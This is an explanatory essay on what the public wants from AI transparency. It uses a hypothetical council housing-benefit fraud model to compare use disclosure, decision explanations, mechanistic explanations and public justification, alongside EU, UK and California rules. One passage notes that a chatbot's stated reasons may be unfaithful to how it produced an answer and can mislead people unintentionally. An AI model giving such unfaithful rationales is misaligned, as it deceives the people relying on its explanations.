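# What the Public Wants from AI Transparency: Disclosure of Use or Explanation of How Models Work

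## Kinds of AI transparency, and what accountability and legitimacy mean

AI transparency is the practice of giving people outside a development team information about an AI system, such as that it exists, what data went into it, how it arrives at its outputs, and who answers for it. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely cited principle in AI ethics and note that there is little agreement on what it means. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven definitions, including the disclosure of how a company collects data and the publication of enough detail for other researchers to reproduce a result. They complain that policymakers make vague demands, engineers build things that may not meet them, and everyone ends up "talking past" each other.

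Someone who asks for transparent AI may want to be told that AI played a part in a decision about her, to know why the decision went against her, or to have somebody, not necessarily herself, understand how the model works internally. An explanation of the model's workings could provide that last kind of understanding and still leave her not knowing why her application failed or whom to complain to.

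### Four statements about one model

A hypothetical city council pays housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. The council cannot check every claim for fraud, so it buys a small neural network, trained on past claims, that scores each new one. Officers check the highest-scoring claims by hand, asking for payslips and tenancy papers, and may delay payment while they do. One claimant, who works irregular shifts and has recently moved home, gets a letter asking for her papers.

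The council could begin with a *use disclosure*, which tells people that an AI system is in use, by whom, for what purpose, with what data and within what limits:

> We use a machine-learning model, bought from a private supplier, to choose which housing-benefit claims our officers check for fraud. The model uses the claim form, our council-tax records and payroll data. An officer, not the model, makes every decision on a claim. In our tests, the model made more mistakes with people whose earnings vary.

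The claimant learns from this that there is something to ask about. The British government has a form for such notices, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template*, on which public bodies set out how and why they use algorithmic tools. The government requires the record from organisations within a defined scope and, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, only recommends it to the broader public sector. *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) explains that the form has a basic tier for people without expertise and a detailed one for civil society organisations, academics and the media. A reporter who compares several councils, or an advice charity that notices the line about varying earnings, may do more with the notice than most claimants will.

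A *decision explanation* is an account, for the person affected, of why the system produced a particular output about her:

> We asked for your papers because the model gave your claim a high score, mainly because your income changed a good deal from month to month and you moved home shortly before you claimed. If your income had been steady, your score would have been below the level at which we check claims.

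The last sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. The claimant can act on this letter, because she or an adviser can tell the council if it has the wrong date for her move or if her employer reports two months' pay at once. But she cannot work out from a letter about one claim how the council treats shift workers in general.

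A *mechanistic explanation* is an account of the internal computation by which a model turns an input into an output:

> One group of units in the network becomes active when monthly income varies. Another responds to recent changes of address. Together they account for most of the final score. When we switch off the income units and run the same claims again, the scores of shift workers fall and other scores barely change.

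Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that seeks accounts like this and tests them by intervening on the network, as the council's engineers do here when they switch units off. An engineer could use the statement to repair the model, and an auditor could use it to look for a hidden proxy for a characteristic the law forbids the council to consider. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match explanations to audiences in roughly this way. They recommend mechanistic methods chiefly to developers, think auditors may need them alongside other methods, and suggest that patients or customers will get more from explanations that link inputs to outcomes. This is design advice and doesn't establish what people want. It is also compatible with an indirect benefit to the claimant, who can do little with a description of network units herself but gains if someone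 else uses it to find a fault.

Finally, the council could offer a *system-level justification*, which means giving public reasons for having the system at all and for how it distributes benefits and burdens.

> Fraud takes money from a fixed housing budget, and checking every claim would delay everyone. We chose to catch more fraud even though this means checking more honest people, and we know that shift workers face more than their share of those checks. We have therefore promised to finish each check within two weeks. The cabinet member for housing made this choice and is accountable for it.

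The term comes from Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency*, which separates five things a government might justify: the decision in an individual case, the decision rule, the choice of what the system optimises, how its makers trained it to do that and how well they did so, and its effects across society. On Pamuk's account, counterfactuals and technical transparency address the individual case and the rule, but citizens who want to judge the system need reasons about the other three. Voters, councillors and claimants' groups are the natural users of these reasons. They may fully understand the council's statement and still reject it because they would weigh fraud against delay differently.

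Even full detail about the network would not reveal why the council chose that balance. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* makes the same distinction between knowing an algorithm's decision model and knowing why officials chose that model and which values guided them. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, make a related distinction about single decisions. They use "transparency" to mean how open an algorithm's inner workings are to scrutiny, and "justifiability" to mean the algorithm's ability to make people understand why a decision is correct.

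Chatbots can also give users information about a *single output*. Suppose the claimant asks a chatbot on the council's website whether rent from a lodger counts as income. Its answer includes a link to the rule and a note that its confidence is high. Smith and colleagues count both source citations and confidence indicators among the features of transparency. The link lets her check the answer against the rule, which may be all she needs, but it doesn't explain how the model produced the answer.

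If the chatbot also gives reasons for its output, those reasons may not be faithful. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches the process that produced the output, and a model can generate fluent reasons that played no part in that process. Mei and colleagues warn that such rationales may even contradict the system's own decision, and so deceive people without anyone intending it.

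### "Explainable", "interpretable", "transparent"

Surveys use words like "transparency" and "explainability" very broadly, in ways that don't match these distinctions. Smith and colleagues' questionnaire lists thirteen "transparency features", including AI disclosure labels, plain-language explanations, independent audits, privacy policies and recourse mechanisms. Some of these are information, while others are ways to check on a company or put things right. The same paper classes model cards and system cards, in which developers report a model's or system's data, tests, limits and risks, as explainability tools, although most of their content is closer to a use disclosure. A respondent who rates "explainable AI" as very important may be picturing a clear letter from the council or a scientist who understands the machine, but the recorded answer would be the same.

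Computer scientists use more specific terms, but not consistently. *Explainable AI* (XAI) is their name for the wider field of methods that make model outputs understandable, often without describing the real internal computation. Many of these methods build a simpler model that imitates the original and then explain the simpler one. Dhar and colleagues report that "explainability" commonly means being able to say in accessible terms why a model gave an output, and that some writers reserve "interpretability" for how directly an expert can understand the internal mechanics. Many others treat the words as synonyms. NIST, the American standards agency, nearly reverses the two meanings. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation ("how"), interpretability concerns the meaning of its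 output for the user ("why"), and transparency concerns "what happened". So an engineer who promises "interpretability" may be thinking of network units, while an official using NIST's definitions would expect something more like the claimant's letter.

In defining transparency, lawyers start from what someone is entitled to know. Recital 27 of the European Union's AI Act, which the commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes, uses "transparency" to cover traceability, explainability, awareness that one is dealing with an AI system, and information about a system's limits and people's rights. *Recital 72* has a narrower audience. It says that deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, should be able to understand how those systems work.

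Data protection law requires another kind of transparency. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the case of a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment and asked for the logic behind it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". This duty does not require the company to hand over the algorithm or provide anything like a map of a network's units.

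In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) offer a way to keep these uses apart. They treat legal entitlements as the demand for information and XAI as part of the supply. They call a system transparent to a person in a given role to the extent that its structure can settle the questions that role legitimately raises. For example, someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see the factors used. The framework deliberately leaves aside whether the person would understand the answer, which is a large omission for a housing-benefit claimant. But it does explain why we can't say whether a system is transparent without specifying to whom and about what.

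### Accountability

People usually recommend transparency as a means to accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens compared the word "accountability" to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. On this definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain its conduct to that forum and defend it, the forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may face consequences.

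In the example, the actor is the council, and its forum might be a committee of councillors, a court or a journalist. The council *informs* the committee about the scoring scheme. Councillors *question* it about why the model does worse with shift workers and who knew. Then they judge, and there may be *consequences*, such as an end to the supplier's contract or the resignation of the cabinet member. Consequences can be informal, and they need not come from the forum. Bovens points out that an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still be very effective in getting people redress. Some scholars would count reporting and debate as accountability even where no consequences can follow. Bovens disagrees, because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information.

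Under this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what an organisation publishes. A council that discloses its use of AI on a web page that no committee has a duty to read has only informed people. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) applies the definition to algorithms, so that a decision-maker owes a justification to the people it decides about and may face a sanction if they find it inadequate. A model cannot owe a justification or face a sanction, so the duty stays with the council and, depending on the contract and the law, its supplier.

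### Legitimacy

*Legitimacy* is the rightfulness of a power to decide. A council could answer every question about its scoring scheme and still lack the right to run it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) puts legitimacy before fairness because the question of whether a system should have power over people comes before the question of how it should use that power.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses in which philosophers and social scientists use the word "legitimacy". In the normative sense, a power is legitimate if it meets some standard of justification. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a power is legitimate if people believe it is. This is called *perceived legitimacy*. The political theorist David Beetham connected the two senses, holding that power is legitimate when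 it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which takes more than people happening to approve of it. Surveys measure perceived legitimacy. A reassuring notice on the council's website might raise it without making the scheme any more justified, and a frank notice about shift workers might lower it.

Legitimacy also has more than one source. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) distinguishes three. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and the responsiveness of those who govern, and output legitimacy comes from policies that work and serve the common good. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process between the two, including its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. For the council, input legitimacy would mean that elected councillors approved the scheme and perhaps that claimants had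 a say in its design. Output legitimacy would mean that the scheme finds fraud and delays few honest claimants. Publishing information about the model falls under throughput legitimacy.

Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results. She adds that even an excellent process cannot make up for either, though a bad one can damage both. The argument concerns the European Union and may not fully apply to a benefits office. If it does, publishing the council's statements, however well written, would not make up for a scheme that nobody voted for and that mostly delays honest claimants.

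### Four positions

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about which kind of information does most for accountability and legitimacy. Advocates of use disclosure hold that people can't question, refuse or vote against a system they have never heard of, so the public should first learn where and why it is used and what data it uses. Advocates of decision explanation hold that people affected by a decision should get reasons they can use to correct or contest it. Those who put internal workings first hold that assurances about a model can't be fully relied on until someone understands the computation behind its behaviour and has tested that understanding. A fourth group wants officials to justify the whole system in public, submit it to independent audit and give people a working way to appeal, with technical explanations supporting those aims.

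## The case for disclosing use, purpose and data

People who put use disclosure first begin with a claimant who gets the council's letter but doesn't know that the council uses a model. She assumes an officer picked her claim at random. She can complain about the delay, but she can't ask whether the model had the right date for her move, or compare notes about it with other shift workers who got the same letter.

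The argument from notice generalises her case in four steps. First, people who do not know that a system is in use cannot object to it, appeal against its part in a decision or opt out of it. Second, the system's purpose, data and scope are choices that people made and can answer for. Third, a layperson can understand a statement of those choices without technical help. Fourth, an organisation can write such a statement for any model, however opaque. If all four steps hold, the public should demand use disclosure first, and can demand it of every organisation that uses a model, before making any other demands.

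### Notice before remedy

The claimant may already have a right to appeal, and a notice gives her something specific to challenge. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study of people who build AI systems, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) argue that useful information helps people object, opt out, judge whether a system is fair and find out who is responsible for it. Even a right to an explanation of a decision depends on notice. The customer in the Austrian credit case could ask for the logic behind an automated assessment only after learning that there had been one.

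But a notice doesn't give anyone the power to refuse. The claimant can't take her claim to a rival council, so she can't avoid the model even after reading about it. Mei and colleagues describe the same problem with privacy notices, where some people accept terms they can't contest because they have no alternative, and others come away falsely believing they are in control. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky go further and suggest that an illusion of control may amount to deceptive design.

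Advocates of use disclosure reply that notice also helps councillors and reporters act on the claimant's behalf. Councillors can end a scheme that she can't opt out of, and a reporter can embarrass the council into changing it, but only if they know it exists. Advocates add that a right to refuse is a separate right, and that a legislature granting one must also require notice, or nobody will use the right. This is a good defence of putting notice first, but in making it, advocates concede that a claimant with nowhere else to go gains very little from being told if no councillor or reporter takes an interest.

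### Choices that somebody made

People at the council decided to look for fraud and not for people who claim less than they are owed, to feed in payroll data, and to score housing benefit but not council-tax discounts. An official can explain and defend decisions like these before a committee, which is what accountability in Bovens's sense requires. Nobody at the council chose the strength of each connection in the network, since those came out of training.

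Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky draw on the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who rejects the idea that AI systems are inscrutable. Kroll argues that people can understand a system through its design goals, how its makers built and optimised it, its inputs, its outputs and what happens when someone uses it. A list of inputs can be revealing even to someone who never sees the model. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky point out that a model given home addresses may in effect be using ethnicity and income, because neighbourhoods differ in both. A claimant who reads that the council's model uses her address can raise that concern herself.

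Disclosing a system's purpose has a weakness, because the stated purpose may not match what the system does. The council says that its model finds fraud, but it trained the model on past claims, which record only the fraud that officers caught. The model may therefore have learned which kinds of people officers used to investigate. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky hold that a system's true purpose lies in the metric it optimises. They give the example of pricing software that might be advertised as finding the market price when it maximises property owners' profits. They also asked builders about their own systems. Of the 25 who answered, 68% thought that the metric matched the stated goal, while the other 32% (eight people) thought that the two differed or doubted that the metric was appropriate. The sample is far too small to show how common the problem is, but all the respondents worked on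 transparency in their own organisations, and some of them would presumably help to write the notices.

One reply is that the organisation can disclose the metric too. "We trained the model to predict which claims our officers would stop for fraud" is no harder to read than "we use the model to find fraud", and it gives a suspicious reader much more to examine. Another is that a published purpose commits the organisation. If the council later uses the scores to decide whom to evict, critics can use the notice to show that it has departed from its stated purpose, which they couldn't do if it had never stated one.

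Someone still has to catch a system's flaws, and that may take more than a notice. Mei and colleagues observe that even experts often don't know how an opaque system gets from input to output, so explainability and interpretability techniques can be prerequisites for honest disclosure. This applies mostly to what a notice tells people about a system's limits. The council could find out by counting errors, without looking inside the network, that its model does worse with people whose earnings vary, but it could not disclose a flaw it never thought to test for.

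General-purpose systems pose a different problem, because a chatbot that drafts letters, answers legal questions and writes code has no single purpose to state. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky accept that this makes it harder to know what to ask, but note that whoever deploys such a system is more likely to have a particular use in mind. So the council can state what its website chatbot is for even if the company that trained the model can't.

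### Plain words, whatever the model

The council's notice about its scoring model was four sentences long, and its most difficult term was "machine-learning model". Mei and colleagues read the research as showing that users tend to want only a basic overview of what a system does, while practitioners need enough detail to debug it or reproduce its results.

An organisation can also disclose how it uses AI when it can't explain the model's decisions. The European Commission, on its page *AI Act*, acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly, for example when applying for a public benefit. Advocates of use disclosure therefore want to begin with what an organisation can always supply. A council that bought its model from a secretive supplier still knows what it uses the model for and which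 records it feeds in, though it may not know what the supplier trained the model on. When Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky asked builders whether they knew where their training and test data came from, 14% of the 22 who answered did not. It is therefore safer to claim that any organisation can disclose use and purpose than that any organisation can disclose training data.

If every organisation that uses AI gives notice of it, people will stop reading the notices. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky call the resulting exhaustion and cynicism "transparency fatigue", and Mei and colleagues warn that too much disclosure can overload people and lower their trust. (Experiments have tested the separate question of whether disclosure itself lowers trust.) The usual reply is to put a short notice where it matters, such as in the letter that asks for the claimant's papers, and to keep the detail in a public register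 for people who want it. A register can work with only a few determined readers, but a notice doesn't help an affected person who skips it, so this reply relies heavily on journalists, charities and officials to read the register on that person's behalf.

### What the rules require, and from when

The European Union, the British government and California have each turned parts of this argument into rules. The EU's AI Act places duties on both deployers and providers (the organisations that develop a system or model and put it on the market).

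| Rule | Who must tell whom | What they must tell | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems tell the people who use them | That they are dealing with AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative systems tell anyone with a detection tool, through a machine-readable mark | That AI made or altered the content | Applies since 2 August 2026, and to older systems since 2 December 2026 |
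| AI Act, Article 50(3) and (4) | Deployers tell the people exposed | That a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, or that AI made a deepfake or certain texts of public interest | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployers of listed high-risk systems tell the people they make decisions about | That they are subject to the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
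| AI Act, Articles 49 and 71 | Providers, and public bodies that deploy, tell the public through an EU database | Who is responsible for the system and what it is for | Start date unclear |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models tell the public | A summary of the content used for training | Applies since 2 August 2025, and to older models from 2 August 2027 |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other public bodies tell the public | How and why they use an algorithmic tool | Applies as government policy |
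| California Assembly Bill 2013 | Developers of generative AI tell the public on their websites | A summary of the training datasets | Applies since 1 January 2026 |

Article 50 is the part of the Act that most people will notice. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August, according to EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) justifies the duty much as the argument from notice would, on the grounds that people who know they are dealing with AI can make informed decisions about its output and avoid relying on it too heavily. AI agents, which book, buy or negotiate for someone, must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, which the Commission justifies partly by accountability.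 Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to the authorities, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

The same guidelines address the problem of ignored notices. A notice doesn't count if people can easily miss it, for example because it is in a manual, under layers of menus or in terms of use that few people read. It must reach them by the start of their first interaction. A provider may leave it out where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission reads that exception narrowly. As the law firm William Fry explains in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), most people have heard of chatbots but may not recognise one when they meet it, and calling it an "assistant" is not enough. The narrow exception protects people who would otherwise be fooled, but it also means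 more notices for everybody else.

Article 50 would do little for the housing-benefit claimant, even if her council were in an EU country. The chatbot that answered her question about the lodger on the council's website would have to identify itself as a machine. But she would not learn that a scoring model had picked out her claim, because the model does not interact with her and the Commission places such decision-support systems outside Article 50(1).

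Article 26(11) is meant to fill this gap. It covers high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, and it applies even where the system only assists a human decision-maker. The council's model would probably qualify. A recital to the Act adds that the notice should include the system's purpose and the type of decision it makes. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start of this duty from August 2026 to December 2027, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The text of the amendments, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. If the council started using its model today and never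 changed the design significantly, this article would not require it to tell the claimant until then, although data protection law might entitle her to some information sooner.

Before a listed system goes on the market, its provider must enter it in an EU database, and a public body that wants to use the system must register that use. According to Bauer Group's *EU Database Registration*, an entry includes the provider's contact details, the system's intended purpose, the countries where it is offered and a link to the instructions for use. The public can read most of the database, but a closed section holds the entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the areas where the people affected are least able to refuse.

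Readers of the public entry must also rely on the provider's own account of what the system is for. A separate technical file must set out what the provider designed the system to optimise, which would expose a mismatch with the stated purpose, but that file is for regulators. A provider that considers its listed system not to be high-risk must still register it, and the 2026 amending law calls this "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Yet the same law made slightly less information public by deleting from the form the provider's short summary of why the system is not high-risk. The provider must keep a record of that assessment, and national authorities can ask for it.

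It is unclear when anyone has to register. The amendments postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and impose most of the duties relating to them, but not the articles on registration, which, as worded, have applied since August 2026. A provider could reasonably argue that it can't register a high-risk system before the definition of one applies.

Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following an official template. The main purpose is to let copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights. The argument from notice applies to them as it does to the benefit claimant, since a novelist can't object to a company's use of her books if she doesn't know about it. The duty doesn't cover the council's small fraud model because it is not general-purpose.

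The British recording standard comes closest to the full use disclosure that the council published. Its designers drew on a deliberative study in which members of the public discussed what they would want to know. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A record covers the tool's purpose, its data, the people responsible for it and the role of humans in its decisions. Its two tiers of detail are one way to give experts enough information without overloading casual readers. But the standard is government policy, not statute, so no regulator can fine a department for leaving a tool out. The government only recommends the standard to local councils, so the claimant's council could have chosen not to publish.

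California's law covers only training data. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a summary of the datasets used to train it. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how it serves the system's intended purpose. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022. It sets no penalty of its own, so it has to be enforced through the state's general rules against unfair business practices.

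## The case for explaining decisions to the people affected

A claimant who has read the council's notice knows that a model helped select her claim, but not why her score was high. The council may have a wrong date on file, or she may have done something she could easily do differently next year, and the notice won't help her find out. Advocates of decision explanation argue that the council owes its reasons to her personally as well as to the public.

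### Planning, correcting and objecting

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the moral case for such a right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), beginning with Kafka's *The Trial*. The officers who arrest Josef K. can't tell him the charge, and the authorities execute him a year later. He can't adjust his conduct to rules he doesn't know or contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Vredenburgh objects to opacity in general, so her argument covers a benefits office that uses only paper as well as one that uses a model.

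Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on the discretion of people in power. A right is justified only if it protects an important and widespread interest against a real threat, nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and nobody could reasonably object to the burden it imposes. The interest here is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to press your own interests within an institution. It includes planning around the rules, getting mistakes and unfair decisions put right, and having some say in what the rules are. Planning depends on being able to get mistakes corrected, since it makes little sense to plan around rules that officials can misapply with impunity. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is important enough to justify a right only in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, which would include a housing-benefit office.

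Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations, even if evidence of unfairness would be easier to supply. Behm, an American, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs that he was qualified for, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. If they learned only their score, they wouldn't know why employers thought the test relevant, and so wouldn't know that they had anything to contest. The argument is persuasive when applicants are told only their score, but less so when the test is audited, because an auditor who finds discrimination can act on it whether or not the applicant understands the test.

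Vredenburgh thinks people are owed an explanation that gives the rule behind a decision, the main reasons for the rule, and general information about what they must do to get the result they want. This differs somewhat from the council's draft letter, which was about a single claim. Vredenburgh also explicitly distinguishes it from counterfactuals, which describe how changing a model's inputs would change its outputs. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it produced false debts for people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their debts without learning how the system had handled their own file.

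Our claimant, who works irregular shifts, would have benefited from the same kind of publicity. But she needs information about her own case, not just the general rule, to find out that the council has counted one of her moves twice. That is the best reason for adding an individual letter to the general account.

Many people will need help with either. When Indiana automated decisions about welfare eligibility, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh therefore includes free access to experts and advocates in the right to explanation. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could, and can explain decisions more cheaply than an office that has to tailor every letter to its reader.

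### Two methods, one claimant

XAI researchers have developed several ways to turn a model's score into reasons for one person. Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation are two of the best known. To see how they work, replace the council's neural network with a formula that uses only the number of times a claimant has recently changed address and the number of documents she has sent in late:

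> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2 + 0.8 × address changes + 0.5 × late documents

The left-hand formula converts z, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1. The council checks a claim if its score exceeds 0.70. Our claimant has moved three times and sent one document late, so her z is −2 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and her score is about 0.71, just above the threshold.

| Situation | Address changes | Late documents | z | Score | Check? |
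|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant now | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | Yes |
| With no late document | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | No |
| With one move fewer | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | No |
| With no late document but one more move | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.77 | Yes |

*Feature attribution* divides a prediction among the inputs. SHAP, a popular version, divides up the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output. Suppose the average claimant has 0.5 address changes and 0.4 late documents, which makes the average z −1.4. Our claimant's z is 2.3 higher. Her address changes account for 0.8 × (3 − 0.5) = 2.0 of this, and her late document for 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. An honest letter based on these figures would tell her that the council is checking her claim mostly because she has moved so often.

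The council's letter instead gave her a *counterfactual explanation* in its sentence about steady income. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. A layperson can use a sentence about her income more easily than the hundreds of weights in even a small network.

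Two such sentences apply to our claimant, who would have avoided the check if she had either sent everything on time or moved one fewer time. She can't undo a move, so a helpful official would write to her about the late document. That advice is true and she can follow it, but it leaves out the factor that raised her score the most. She might reasonably conclude that the council checks people who are careless with paperwork, when it mainly checks people who move house.

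Wachter and colleagues' method searches for the smallest change to a person's data that produces the desired result, even if another change would be more helpful to know about. Someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change, and they suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies from person to person. If claimants typically differ by two address changes but only one late document, then one fewer move counts as a change of 1/2 and one fewer late document as a change of 1. The method would choose the advice about moving, which she can't use. For this reason the paper recommends offering several different counterfactuals and considering what a person can change.

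Wachter and colleagues also tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. With a crude measure of distance, some of the counterfactuals gave a student a fractional race, and one included a grade average of minus 1.6. When the researchers allowed only real values for race, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network was using race against them. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, just as the letter about the late document doesn't show that moving house was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is probably better than explanations of single decisions at finding systematic bias.

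Neither method shows whether address changes should count at all. People move because a landlord has sold the flat, or to escape a violent partner. The council could send the claimant the same figures and advice whether or not it had a good reason to treat frequent moves as a sign of fraud. Pamuk makes a similar criticism of counterfactuals, and Vredenburgh's version of the right would address it by requiring the council to give its reasons for the rule.

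### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation relying on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation.

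The Court of Justice took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an assessment rated her credit as poor. Yet the credit company had sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, and had told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting". The Court said that if the real assessment differed from what the credit company had told her, the credit company must explain the difference.

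An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought the customer needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could verify the company's account. The Court of Justice held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough, but that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. The Court added that the judges in Vienna could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

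If the council were in an EU country and the ruling applied to it, sending the claimant the formula for z would probably not be enough. A letter that mentioned only the late document would arguably fail too, because she couldn't tell from it that the council had used her address history. The ruling supports counterfactual explanations but also gives a claimant grounds to object to one that omits the main factor.

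Companies can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret either. Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion.

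The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The rule doesn't apply to that refusal unless the employee merely rubber-stamped the recommendation. The Court had already narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Our claimant could argue that officers check every claim above 0.70, so in practice the model's score determines who gets checked. She would also have to show that the check affects her significantly, which would be easier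 if the delay left her unable to pay her rent.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human takes a real part. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with some exceptions, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken", wording that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets beside the GDPR's. If an officer stopped our claimant's benefit after a check, the council would have to explain the score's role and the main elements of the decision to stop payment. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

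It is unclear how much an explanation of "the main elements" must contain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which examines credit scoring, argues that the methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that "explanation" should be interpreted broadly, as part of "justifiable AI". Under a broad interpretation, the council might have to defend its use of address changes as well as report their weight, while under a narrower one it could report only the weight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists official guidance on several parts of the Act, including prohibited practices and the labelling of AI-generated content, but none on Article 86.

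Article 86's starting date is as unclear as that of the duty to register. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), the July 2026 amendments do not change the starting dates of obligations they don't specifically address. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because it is outside the postponed sections, but deployers can argue that nothing counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027.

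### Explanations that mislead

Suppose the claimant takes the council's advice and sends everything on time next year, but has to move once more. Her score rises to 0.77 and the council checks her again. Nothing in its letter was false, but she assumed, as most people would, that the advice would still work if something else in her life changed.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines this assumption and two others that people might naturally make. One is that doing more than the advice requires will also work, so that someone told to save £10,000 will be just as safe with £12,000. The other is that similar people would get the same advice. With a complex model, all three assumptions can be wrong, and the person reading the explanation cannot tell whether they are. The researchers prove that a counterfactual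 is uninformative about the model's behaviour if it is not stable under changes either to the suggested data or to the person's original data.

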